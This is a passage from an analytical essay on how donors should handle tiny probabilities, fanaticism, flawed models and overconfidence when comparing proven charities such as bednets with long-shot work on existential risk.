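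The heavy-tail objection applies here too. This normal prior has such thin tails that the probability of a true value above 10 is less than one in 10^23, so Karnofsky had almost ruled out enormous benefits before considering the mugger's claim. Toby Ord objected in the comments that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior (one where the logarithm of the value is normally distributed) was right for such cases.

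Other priors give very different answers. Suppose every action has a value of at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds v is 1/v². The average value is then 2. If a mugger's claim has an error as large as the claim itself, the adjusted value stays close to 2, however large the claim. But if the chance of exceeding v is 1/√v, the adjusted value rises roughly with the square root of the claim. A claim of one million has an adjusted value of about 2,000, so a large enough promise will always succeed. That prior has an infinite average, which is a problem for anyone who holds it even if no mugger appears. Nobody can choose between these priors from ordinary experience, because they differ on outcomes too rare for anyone to have observed.

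Karnofsky's formula is therefore a good reason to ignore a stranger's bare assertion, if one thinks huge benefits are as rare as a thin-tailed prior implies. It is a weaker objection to work on dangers for which there is independent evidence. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky, argues against extending his reasoning to charities that try to prevent extinction.

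### The argument for fanaticism

Even if the probabilities are exactly right, ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Fanaticism is the view that for any finite good one could have for certain, and any chance above zero, some larger finite good would be better to have at that chance. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) shows that much weaker assumptions also imply it.

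The simplest argument uses a chain of trades. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
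|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, since the holder gives up a thousandth of the chance for ten times the prize. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), the last ticket is better than the first. But anyone who holds the last ticket will almost certainly die that night. The devil could have started with a larger sure prize or continued to a smaller probability, so the argument leads to fanaticism in general.

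The argument does not require multiplying values by probabilities. Anyone who rejects its conclusion must either deny that "better than" is transitive or refuse at least one of the trades.

### What the escapes cost

Someone who denies transitivity can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But the devil could then charge a small fee to exchange the last ticket for the first and start again.

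Someone who refuses a trade must hold that, at some point in the chain, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas show how strong this claim is with a raffle that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the prize changes so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise, which is surely better. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the main prize by ten and taking one life from the lesser prize, a win saves 10^1003 lives 99% of the time and nobody otherwise. Anyone who thinks this final raffle is no better than the original must reject at least one of the changes, even though each saves ten times as many lives in 99% of wins and only one fewer in the rest.

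One might refuse because value has an upper limit, so that once a prize is good enough, a larger one adds almost nothing. Many economists use a version of this idea, in which the usefulness of an outcome levels off. This answers the mugger, because no promise can be worth more than the limit. But suppose ten billion happy years would come very close to the limit, and a person must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a person with such a limit may have to choose the first bet, because the extra second matters more than the extra years.

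If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, the value of helping someone can also depend on people nobody can now affect. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world is already close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly improve it. Wilkinson makes the same objection using the example of ancient Egypt, whose history should not affect which charity a donor supports today.

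Another way to refuse is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. By Wilkinson's account, Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but people live only once and can't take enough extremely unlikely gambles to expect a win. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, so maximising expected value could still be a good policy for all of them together.

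That reply is convincing when the gambles are independent, as when many donors fund unrelated medical research. It is less convincing for extinction, because everyone who donates to prevent it is betting on the same future. A million donors can raise the chance of success, but their wins and losses can't average out.

Beckstead and Thomas raise a technical problem for Monton's proposal. Any outcome can be split into finer ones. "Ten happy years" covers countless slightly different lives, each with a minute probability, so a person who ignored every improbable outcome would ignore all of them. They repair the proposal by ignoring only the extremely good and extremely bad ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But under the repaired rule, if the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one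 life. The rule also allows some long shots, since it ranks any sure good below a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of something large enough.

Accepting fanaticism also leads to problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives a half chance of 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value would exchange any prize she won for another play of the same gamble. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar problem for every fanatical view. They also show that, on minimal further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. A donor who reasoned this way would disregard how many lives a charity could save, even if the number were the 10^16 in Bostrom's calculation, and look for whichever charity was most likely to produce an infinite reward.

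Wilkinson thinks rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. He adds that intuition is a poor guide here because people often treat even a 1% chance as zero. But that tendency also gives a donor less reason to trust her own estimates of much smaller chances.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

The philosopher Christian Tarsney found that even people who reject expected value may have to accept many long shots. His argument, which Wilkinson adopts and extends, relies on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value and a better chance of reaching some levels. Almost everyone agrees that a dominant option is better.

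The donor in the earlier example can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-ten-billion chance of securing 10^14 lives. Neither option dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least one life and the second is more likely to save more than one. But if the total value of the world is what matters, she must also account for everything she can't affect, and she is very unsure how good or bad that is.

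Saving one life lifts the world's total past a given level only if the total would otherwise fall short by less than one life, while a successful long shot does so even if the shortfall would have been trillions of lives. Suppose uncertainty about everything else follows a Cauchy distribution, a symmetrical curve with very heavy tails, and half the probability lies within ten billion lives of the centre. Saving one life then raises the chance that the total reaches the central level by about 3 in 100 billion, while the long shot raises it by about 5 in 100 billion. The long shot also raises the chance of reaching every other level by more, so it dominates saving one life.

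This works only if her uncertainty is wide and heavy-tailed enough. A chance a million times smaller would require a million times as much uncertainty, and the argument fails if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney expects the argument to cover many gambles with chances down to one in a billion, and probably much smaller ones, because people are so uncertain about the number of inhabited planets.

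Wilkinson uses the result to challenge those who reject fanaticism. Suppose a donor is unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, but knows that once she learned the answer, whatever it was, she would not prefer the long shot. Dominance still requires her to choose the long shot until she has done the research. That is a strange position, but the whole argument takes the one-in-ten-billion chance as given, so it can't help a donor who doesn't know whether the chance is a thousand times smaller.

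### Planning for one's own mistakes

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue to connect the puzzle to errors of judgement. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that he will meet another mugger tomorrow, and asks him to decide now how he will respond, bearing in mind that he may misjudge the mugger's honesty.

They begin with two equally common types of mugger, one with a 10^−16 chance of keeping his promise and the other with a 10^−20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger asks Pascal to guess his chance of keeping the promise, then offers a prize that makes the deal look 50% better than keeping the wallet, which is worth one happy day. If Pascal guesses 10^−16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 happy days. That offer is worth only 0.75 days on average, so Pascal should plan to refuse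 it, even though it will look good at the time. If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger must offer 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth more than 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore accept only the offer from the mugger he trusts less.

Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and use the average. Arnauld answers that in real life people have some ability to judge honesty, so Pascal should adjust his estimate somewhat, though he could misjudge how much.

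A more realistic model measures errors in factors of ten. Suppose the true chance is 10^−15 and Pascal is equally likely to estimate 10^−16, 10^−15 or 10^−14. He is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, but his average estimate is 3.7 × 10^−15, nearly four times the truth, because the high error adds much more than the low one subtracts. So people can overstate tiny probabilities on average even if they are no more prone to guess too high than too low.

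How far Pascal should correct his estimate depends on his prior. Suppose he starts with a best guess of 10^−20 and a standard deviation of two factors of ten, and his estimates have an error of three factors of ten. If he later estimates a chance of 10^−12, he should divide it by about 225. He should then refuse an offer that seems to return 100 times the wallet's value, but accept one that seems to return 1,000 times. If he estimates 10^−20, he should multiply it by about 1,500, since the true chance could be much higher but can't be much lower in absolute terms. (Russell's text centres the prior on 10^−16, but the factors it gives fit a centre of 10^−20. With the stated centre, Pascal should raise an estimate of 10^−12 by a factor of about 2.6.)

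The correction is always finite, so a mugger who can promise anything will eventually make an offer large enough to overcome it. Russell therefore leaves the normative problem unsolved. The correction is more useful in practice, because when a donor compares bednets with a speculative project, nobody raises the prize to overcome her objections. The long shot that seemed to save 10,000 lives for $5,000 would still be worth about 44 lives if divided by 225, but only a tenth of a life if divided by 100,000.

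### From the risk to one donor's effect

Most advocates of work on existential risk say they don't need fanaticism, because they think the chance of catastrophe this century is at least several per cent and that a serious effort could reduce it noticeably. *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) argues that it is hard to find a principle that undermines the main longtermist projects (those meant to improve the far future) without also undermining the case for voting, wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo also calls it naive to claim that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Petra Kosonen) argues that ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but does not refute longtermism.

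The reply in terms of percentages can obscure the differences between the probability of a catastrophe, the amount by which a whole field could reduce it and the amount by which one donor could reduce it. If the risk is 10% and $1 billion of work would remove a tenth of it, or one percentage point, a $5,000 donor's proportional share is a one-in-20-million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

Voting in a large election also offers a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. If 100 million people vote and any margin up to five million votes either way is equally likely, one more vote has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate would do $100 worth of good for each of 300 million people, a vote for that candidate has an expected value of $3,000. Few people would consider it fanatical to vote for that reason.

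The comparison also shows the problem with applying a probability threshold to each person separately. If 200,000 donors each ignored a one-in-20-million chance of preventing extinction, together they would give up a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk. By contrast, if a million of the mugger's victims each had an independent 10^−16 chance of receiving what he promised, the chance that any of them did would still be only one in ten billion.

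If the figures for the donor are right, she hardly needs to consider future generations. A one-in-20-million chance of saving the eight billion people now alive saves 400 lives in expectation for $5,000, while bednets would save about one for the same money. But on the minimum figures for artificial intelligence that Greaves and MacAskill use, the donor's chance is one in 20 billion, which saves 0.4 present lives in expectation and makes bednets the better choice. For someone who counts only people alive today, the decision depends on a thousandfold difference between two guesses about what $1 billion would achieve.

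High estimates of existential risk also make it harder to argue that humanity has an enormous future. *High risk, low reward* argues that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism about existential risk greatly reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe. For example, if each century carries a 10% risk, humanity can expect only about nine more full centuries after surviving this one. At ten billion lives a century, that is 90 billion lives instead of Bostrom's 10^16. Advocates can avoid this by arguing that the danger is temporary, but that claim about the distant future also needs evidence.

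The effect of a vote is also much easier to estimate than the effect of a donation to prevent extinction. Forecasters can compare predicted margins with the results of many past elections, and each vote adds one to a published total. Nobody has a record of prevented extinctions from which to estimate what a billion dollars would achieve. The next donation may also achieve less than its proportional share if the best projects already have money, or nothing if a larger donor would have filled the gap.

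A voter also knows which candidate her vote helps, but a donor to a speculative project may be less sure that it will do more good than harm. Suppose the donor thinks her money has a six in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a five in ten billion chance of causing one. The net benefit is one in ten billion, and it disappears if she has underestimated the chance of harm by a sixth.

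## Errors in the structure of simplified models

Analysts usually test a model with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs one at a time and see how the answer changes. This shows how wrong the answer could be if the formula is right, but not how much the answer would change if a missing term were added. For example, a donor can test how much her estimate depends on the chance of doing harm only if her model includes that chance. Otherwise, she can vary every other input and never notice the omission.

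The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model left out the energy from one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the total. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the case to show that experts can make such a mistake even in a hard science and when they know the stakes are high. The paper distinguishes errors in a model from errors in the theory behind it and errors in the calculation. Lord Kelvin had the wrong theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old (it is about 4.5 billion). Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, so he could not include the heat it produces. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

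### When the argument itself may be wrong

A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the report's one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the published figure. Doubling the published figure would change the total by only 0.1%.

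The chance of a flaw in the report may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as much as the leading ones, and a paper can be flawed without being retracted. They also looked at the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance that the collider would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

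The collider's safety case was flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural particle collisions as evidence of safety. If those collisions had been catastrophic, nobody would have been alive to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw after the collider had run for five years. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a danger.

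A flaw in a safety argument therefore does not make disaster likely. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance of error in the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, and concludes that this makes up most of the upper bound on the risk. Estimating the risk itself requires multiplying the chance of error by P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what that is. They instead work backwards from the risk society would accept. If that is at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought that anyone who relied on so low a figure should have to argue for it.

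Doubt about an argument can also lower a risk estimate. An argument might imply a 50% chance of catastrophe but have a 50% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 2%. The combined risk is then 26%. Ord and colleagues stress the upward correction because they are discussing tiny probabilities, which have little room to fall.

Model uncertainty alone doesn't favour bednets over a donation with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction, because it could raise or lower that donation's expected value. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the donor's model is wrong and her real chance of success is one in a million. Her overall chance rises to about 11 in ten billion. But if the model had instead missed a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the donation would be harmful on balance.

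### The value of one safer century

A model that omits a factor can overstate the value of preventing a catastrophe as well as misestimate its probability. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one. That is five centuries if the risk is 20% and fifty if it is 2%.

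Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

In the model, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future that lasts five centuries on average, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of one that lasts fifty, so both are worth half a century of human life. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century, although the model sets no limit on how long humanity might last.

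Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the estimated value of reducing risk, but not by much for someone who thinks the risk is high. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries in the simple model, 0.5 if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5 if it grows with the square of time.

Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures made the earlier $5,000 donation to reduce AI risk worth 5,000 expected lives, because they assumed ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries. If every century carries a 20% risk, surviving this one leads to only 50 billion future lives on average, and the donation is worth 2.5 lives, about twice what bednets would save. But this calculation combines a total risk of 20% with Greaves and MacAskill's minimum of 0.1% for AI, and few pessimists hold both views. If AI accounts for half of the total risk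 and $1 billion still removes 1% of AI's share, the donation is worth 250 lives. The correction removes most of the original advantage but doesn't settle which option is better.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists confuse cumulative risk with the risk in each period, ignore background risk and neglect population dynamics.

Bostrom's claim that cutting extinction risk by 10^−8 saves 10^8 lives concerns cumulative risk over the whole future. It assumes that the cut gives humanity a 10^−8 chance of lasting ten million centuries. For humanity to have that chance, the risk would have to be below about two in a million in each of those centuries, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The seemingly tiny cut therefore requires the risk per century to fall roughly a hundred thousandfold, and later generations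 would have to keep it that low.

Background risk is the risk of human extinction from all other causes. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme to cut biological extinction risk by 1% might cost as little as 12.5 cents per year of life saved, if the population would otherwise stay at ten billion for a million years. With a total extinction risk of 20% a century, that lowest estimate rises to $50, because something else would probably kill the people the programme saved. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad compares this with about $100 per life-year for the best global health programmes. With a total risk of 1% a century, however, the programme would still cost less than that on the highest estimates of biological risk.

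Estimates of a vast future population also tend to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. On that projection, if $5,000 buys a one-in-20-billion chance of preventing extinction, it saves 1 to 1.5 future lives in expectation, about as many as it would save if spent on bednets. Projecting one fertility rate over many centuries is itself a bold simplification, and Thorstad says such forecasts could be wrong.

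He also tests a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending to prevent extinction beats spending on global health if the later risk of extinction is below 1.34% a century. If colonists take a thousand years to build up each new planet before moving on, the risk has to be below 0.145% a century. Varying Tarsney's original estimate of the extinction risk would not have shown that the pause mattered.

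"Mistakes" may be too strong a word for these omissions, which concern what will happen in the future. A longtermist could accept all of Thorstad's arithmetic and still reject his assumptions.

### If the danger passes

Many longtermists think that the next few centuries are unusually dangerous and that risk will fall sharply if humanity survives them. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. The table, from *High risk, low reward*, gives the value, in centuries like this one, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

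| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The hypothesis can make preventing extinction enormously valuable again, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown either. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad answers that many countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would give those governments at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, which is far too small an increase. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's formal model, societies value extra consumption less as they grow richer, and spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad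 objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame new technology, and that it assumes societies will spend the right amount on safety. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by bringing the other risks under control.

The hypothesis can affect the answer even if it is improbable. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, complains that academic critics of longtermism pay too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose a donor gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table and a 99% chance to a constant 20% risk. The expected value of the cut is 0.01 × 160 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 1.7 centuries, seventeen times the figure from the constant-risk model. If the later risk in the favourable case were a hundred times lower, the same 1% chance would contribute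 160 centuries.

That is a good reply to anyone who treats the constant-risk model as settled. But it makes the answer depend almost entirely on the weight given to the most optimistic model, and the person proposing that model, like the mugger, can always promise a larger benefit. The donor has no track record for judging whether the weight should be 1% or one in a million.

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to cover more complicated patterns of risk and effects that last for different lengths of time. A sensitivity analysis can then vary some assumptions that were previously fixed, but only those that someone has thought of.

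### Benefits that arrive in lumps

Models of ordinary charity can have the wrong structure too. Evaluators often divide a programme's past benefits by its past costs and expect the next dollar to do about as much good. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this "myopic marginalism". This approach works for bednets, since the next thousand nets should protect about as many children as the last thousand, but it fails when a project achieves nothing until it passes a threshold. In their example, one farmer can't move a heavy rock in a field but two can, so an owner who judged labour by what the first farmer achieved alone would never hire a second.

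The main examples are harmful customs that persist because each family suffers if it abandons them alone. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. Suppose a campaign against child marriage has spent $1 million without changing anything, and success would spare 10,000 girls. An evaluator judging by past results would predict that the next $5,000 will achieve nothing. If the campaign succeeds after spending another $1 million, its average cost will be $200 per girl. The evaluator might then tell a new donor that $5,000 spares 25 girls, even though the custom has already ended and the money would spare none.

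Defenders of expected value can reply, as they do about voting, that the donor only needs to know how likely her money is to carry the campaign across the threshold, not where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next $1 million, and no other money will follow, her $5,000 has a 0.5% chance of reaching it and spares 50 girls in expectation.

Côté and Steuwer reply that campaigners rarely know enough to make this calculation reliably. If the threshold could lie anywhere in the next $100 million, the expected number of girls who benefit falls from 50 to 0.5. Past campaigns are a poor guide, because the threshold depends on the custom and on local conditions. Footbinding existed only in China, so its opponents had no earlier case to learn from. Economists sometimes divide credit for a joint achievement using the Shapley value, which is the average of what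 a contributor adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined. But calculating it requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would have achieved.

This is a strong reason to distrust the estimate, but a weaker reason to abandon expected marginal effects altogether, since the donor still has to choose. The objection also applies to the long shots that effective altruists already fund. Preventing extinction is an all-or-nothing benefit, and nobody knows where its threshold lies either.

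Côté and Steuwer are more convincing about what a low score means. If a method can't detect lumpy benefits, its failure to find any is hardly evidence that a campaign does little good. They conclude that a donor may reasonably prefer well-proven programmes because she dislikes acting on unknown probabilities, but that she may also reasonably support the less proven kind. If every careful donor chose the proven programmes, money would keep going to health and income, which are easier to measure, rather than to causes such as ending oppression. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* similarly questions the movement's assumption that returns diminish as spending rises.

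Even a programme with steady benefits can have a marginal effect of zero. Budolfson and Spears treat the good done by an extra dollar as the product of how much a donation adds to the charity's budget, how much a larger budget adds to its activity, and how much good the extra activity does. If a wealthy funder tops up the charity to the same budget whatever other people give, a small donor adds nothing to the budget and so does no good through the charity, however effective its work. (The funder may spend the money saved on something else.)

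Basnak, who works for a grant-maker, acknowledges that it tends to rely on average cost-effectiveness. She argues that the difference between average and marginal cost-effectiveness matters less when the grant-maker supplies most of a group's money, and it supplies 70% to 100% for many newer groups. Her argument is reasonable for deciding whether to fund a group at all, but less helpful for deciding how much to give. If the first 90% of a budget does $10 of good per dollar and the rest does $1, the average is $9.10, but cutting the last tenth would lose only $1 of good for each dollar saved.

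### Replacing a vague problem with a precise one

The campaign's donor could get an answer by making up a probability for every possible threshold. Chris Smith, the former GiveWell analyst, thinks such moves often leave people worse off. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he borrows the writer David Chapman's phrase "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard, vague problem with one that looks simple but turns out to be at least as troublesome. The usual sign is a promise that an easy method would solve everything if people had something they generally lack. Smith's main example is the idea that all uncertainty comes down to probabilities. A donor could easily pick the best option if she knew the probability and value of every outcome, but she doesn't know them.

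Smith accepts that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because people have seen plenty of coin tosses, but he considers other probabilities "hazy". For example, he first guessed that the chance of anyone developing whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a brain on a computer) in his lifetime was one in 10,000, then one in 100, and finally settled on one in 1,000. A plain average of his first two guesses would have been about one in 200, so the way he chose a number between them changed the answer fivefold.

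Smith makes the same complaint about Bayesian solutions to the optimizer's curse, which replace the question of how good a charity is with the question of which prior to use. Karnofsky had said that people can rarely calculate the Bayesian adjustment explicitly. Smith finds this odd, because anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation, even if their reasons for the prior are poor. He thinks Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more like a general method than it is.

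GiveWell's deworming model is based on a study that found a large effect on later income. The recorded health improvements don't easily explain this effect, and the study also found an equally puzzling shift in the jobs people did. An analyst can enter a probability that the income gains will recur elsewhere, but this can hide the fact that she doesn't know what caused them.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, had argued that people must turn all their uncertainty into probabilities because they have to act. Smith disagrees, and a donor's choice does commit her to less than Soares suggests. If she goes by expected value and chooses to save one life for certain over a chance of saving 10^14, she must think the chance is below one in 10^14. She needn't decide whether it is one in 10^15 or one in 10^30. She would need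 a more exact figure only to compare it with other long shots.

Smith's criticism could also apply to the formula for flawed arguments. Someone who used it to calculate a final risk would replace a vague doubt about a report with two probabilities that are no easier to judge. The formula needs much less precision when used as a warning against taking tiny risk estimates literally. Ord and colleagues point out that even a reader who thinks their argument is 90% likely to be wrong should raise a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

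### Effects nobody can foresee

Every model also has to stop counting consequences at some point. Philosophers including Hilary Greaves have raised the problem of cluelessness, which is that people can hardly tell how their acts will affect the distant future, although those effects may outweigh the ones they can see. In an example from Thorstad, a driver might run over the future founder of a world government, or the founder's chief opponent, and it is unclear which would be worse.

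It is reasonable to assume that unknown effects cancel out when nobody has a reason to expect them to favor one option. Ord and colleagues make this assumption about dropping a pencil, since not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. With aid, there are reasons to expect both benefits and harms. A charity that provides health care saves lives, but Côté and Steuwer warn that it can also lead a government to neglect its own services, with serious long-term harm. A donor can't assume that such effects balance exactly.

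Some longtermists reply that reducing the risk of extinction avoids the problem. They argue that people can identify some of today's dangers and act against them, and that if the future is likely to be good, people needn't know its details to want humanity to reach it. Thorstad doubts this because if earlier estimates missed three factors that change the value of preventing extinction by orders of magnitude, they have probably missed others. His three corrections all lower the value, but another correction might raise it. He notes that digital minds designed to value expansion could come much closer than humans to filling the available space.

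## Experiments on how people judge probabilities and effects

Even a model with the right structure needs numbers, and many of them come from people's judgement. Psychologists have tested such judgements since the 1950s, mostly by asking students questions with known answers. Few of these experiments involved charities, so each is evidence only about the part of a charity model that it resembles.

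### Ranges that miss the truth

In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students at Harvard Business School, all of whom knew the basics of decision analysis, to estimate ten unknown quantities. For each one, the students gave a range that should have contained the true value half the time. Only a third of the true values fell inside these ranges. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) calculates that the ranges would have had to be about one and a half times as wide to contain half of the true values, assuming normally distributed errors. The students also gave much wider ranges. In one group, the true values should have fallen outside these wider ranges 2% of the time, but did so 46% of the time.

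The same error would noticeably change a charity estimate. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme's cost per life saved is between $4,000 and $9,000. If she is as overprecise as the Harvard students, her range should run from about $3,200 to $11,300. (The adjustment uses ratios because a cost can't be negative.) Alpert and Raiffa found large differences between people and between questions, so no single multiplier suits everyone. Asking people to check their ranges can also backfire. When Hession and McCarthy (1974) told 37 graduate students to make sure that their inner ranges covered half the probability, most of the changes the students made narrowed the ranges.

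To measure overestimation and overprecision separately, Moore and Healy paid 82 students to take 18 quizzes of ten questions each and to estimate how likely each possible score was. Ranges that the students considered 90.5% likely to contain their score contained it 73.1% of the time. On hard quizzes, the students got 0.71 answers right on average but believed they had got 1.50. On easy quizzes, they got 8.86 right and believed they had got 8.64. Their estimates for the medium quizzes were correct on average.

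Moore and Healy explain the errors on hard and easy quizzes as shrinkage. Before each quiz, the students expected to get about half the answers right. Afterwards they had only a rough idea of their score, so it was reasonable to move their estimates towards what they had expected. In the same way, an evaluator who expects most programmes to work moderately well will overrate the failures and underrate the outstanding ones, even if she reasons perfectly.

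In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) investigated why people give ranges that are too narrow. They asked 594 people questions such as how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia spends commuting. Participants assigned probabilities to several ranges of minutes, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about ten percentage points on average. Their answers were roughly as spread out as real commuting times, which would have been right if they had known the real distribution, but they didn't widen the spread to allow for not knowing it. When the researchers told some participants the median, their answers became more accurate but hardly any narrower, so participants with less information were about as confident as those with more.

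An analyst would make this mistake if she based her range for malaria deaths in the next village only on how much deaths vary between villages. Her range would leave out the possibility that the survey behind her figures was wrong about every village.

Experience does not reliably prevent overprecision. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts that professional economists have made in a survey since 1968. The economists were 53% confident on average, but only 23% of their forecasts were correct. When they were completely certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports on an analysis of the same survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that forecasters were fairly accurate about the near term and overconfident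 about events a year or two away. The benefits in charity models often arrive much later. For example, GiveWell's deworming estimate depends on what treated children will earn as adults.

### Rare events and the wording of questions

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to estimate how many people died each year from each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Telling them to avoid these biases did not help.

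People were better at ranking causes of death than at estimating how many people each one killed. When they compared two causes, they were seldom wrong about which killed more people, unless it killed less than twice as many as the other. There were exceptions. For example, students thought that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones. Pachur re-examined that conclusion in *The perception of dramatic risks* and summed up the findings as "Biased media, but unbiased minds". The dispute is about dramatic causes, not the general tendency to overestimate small numbers.

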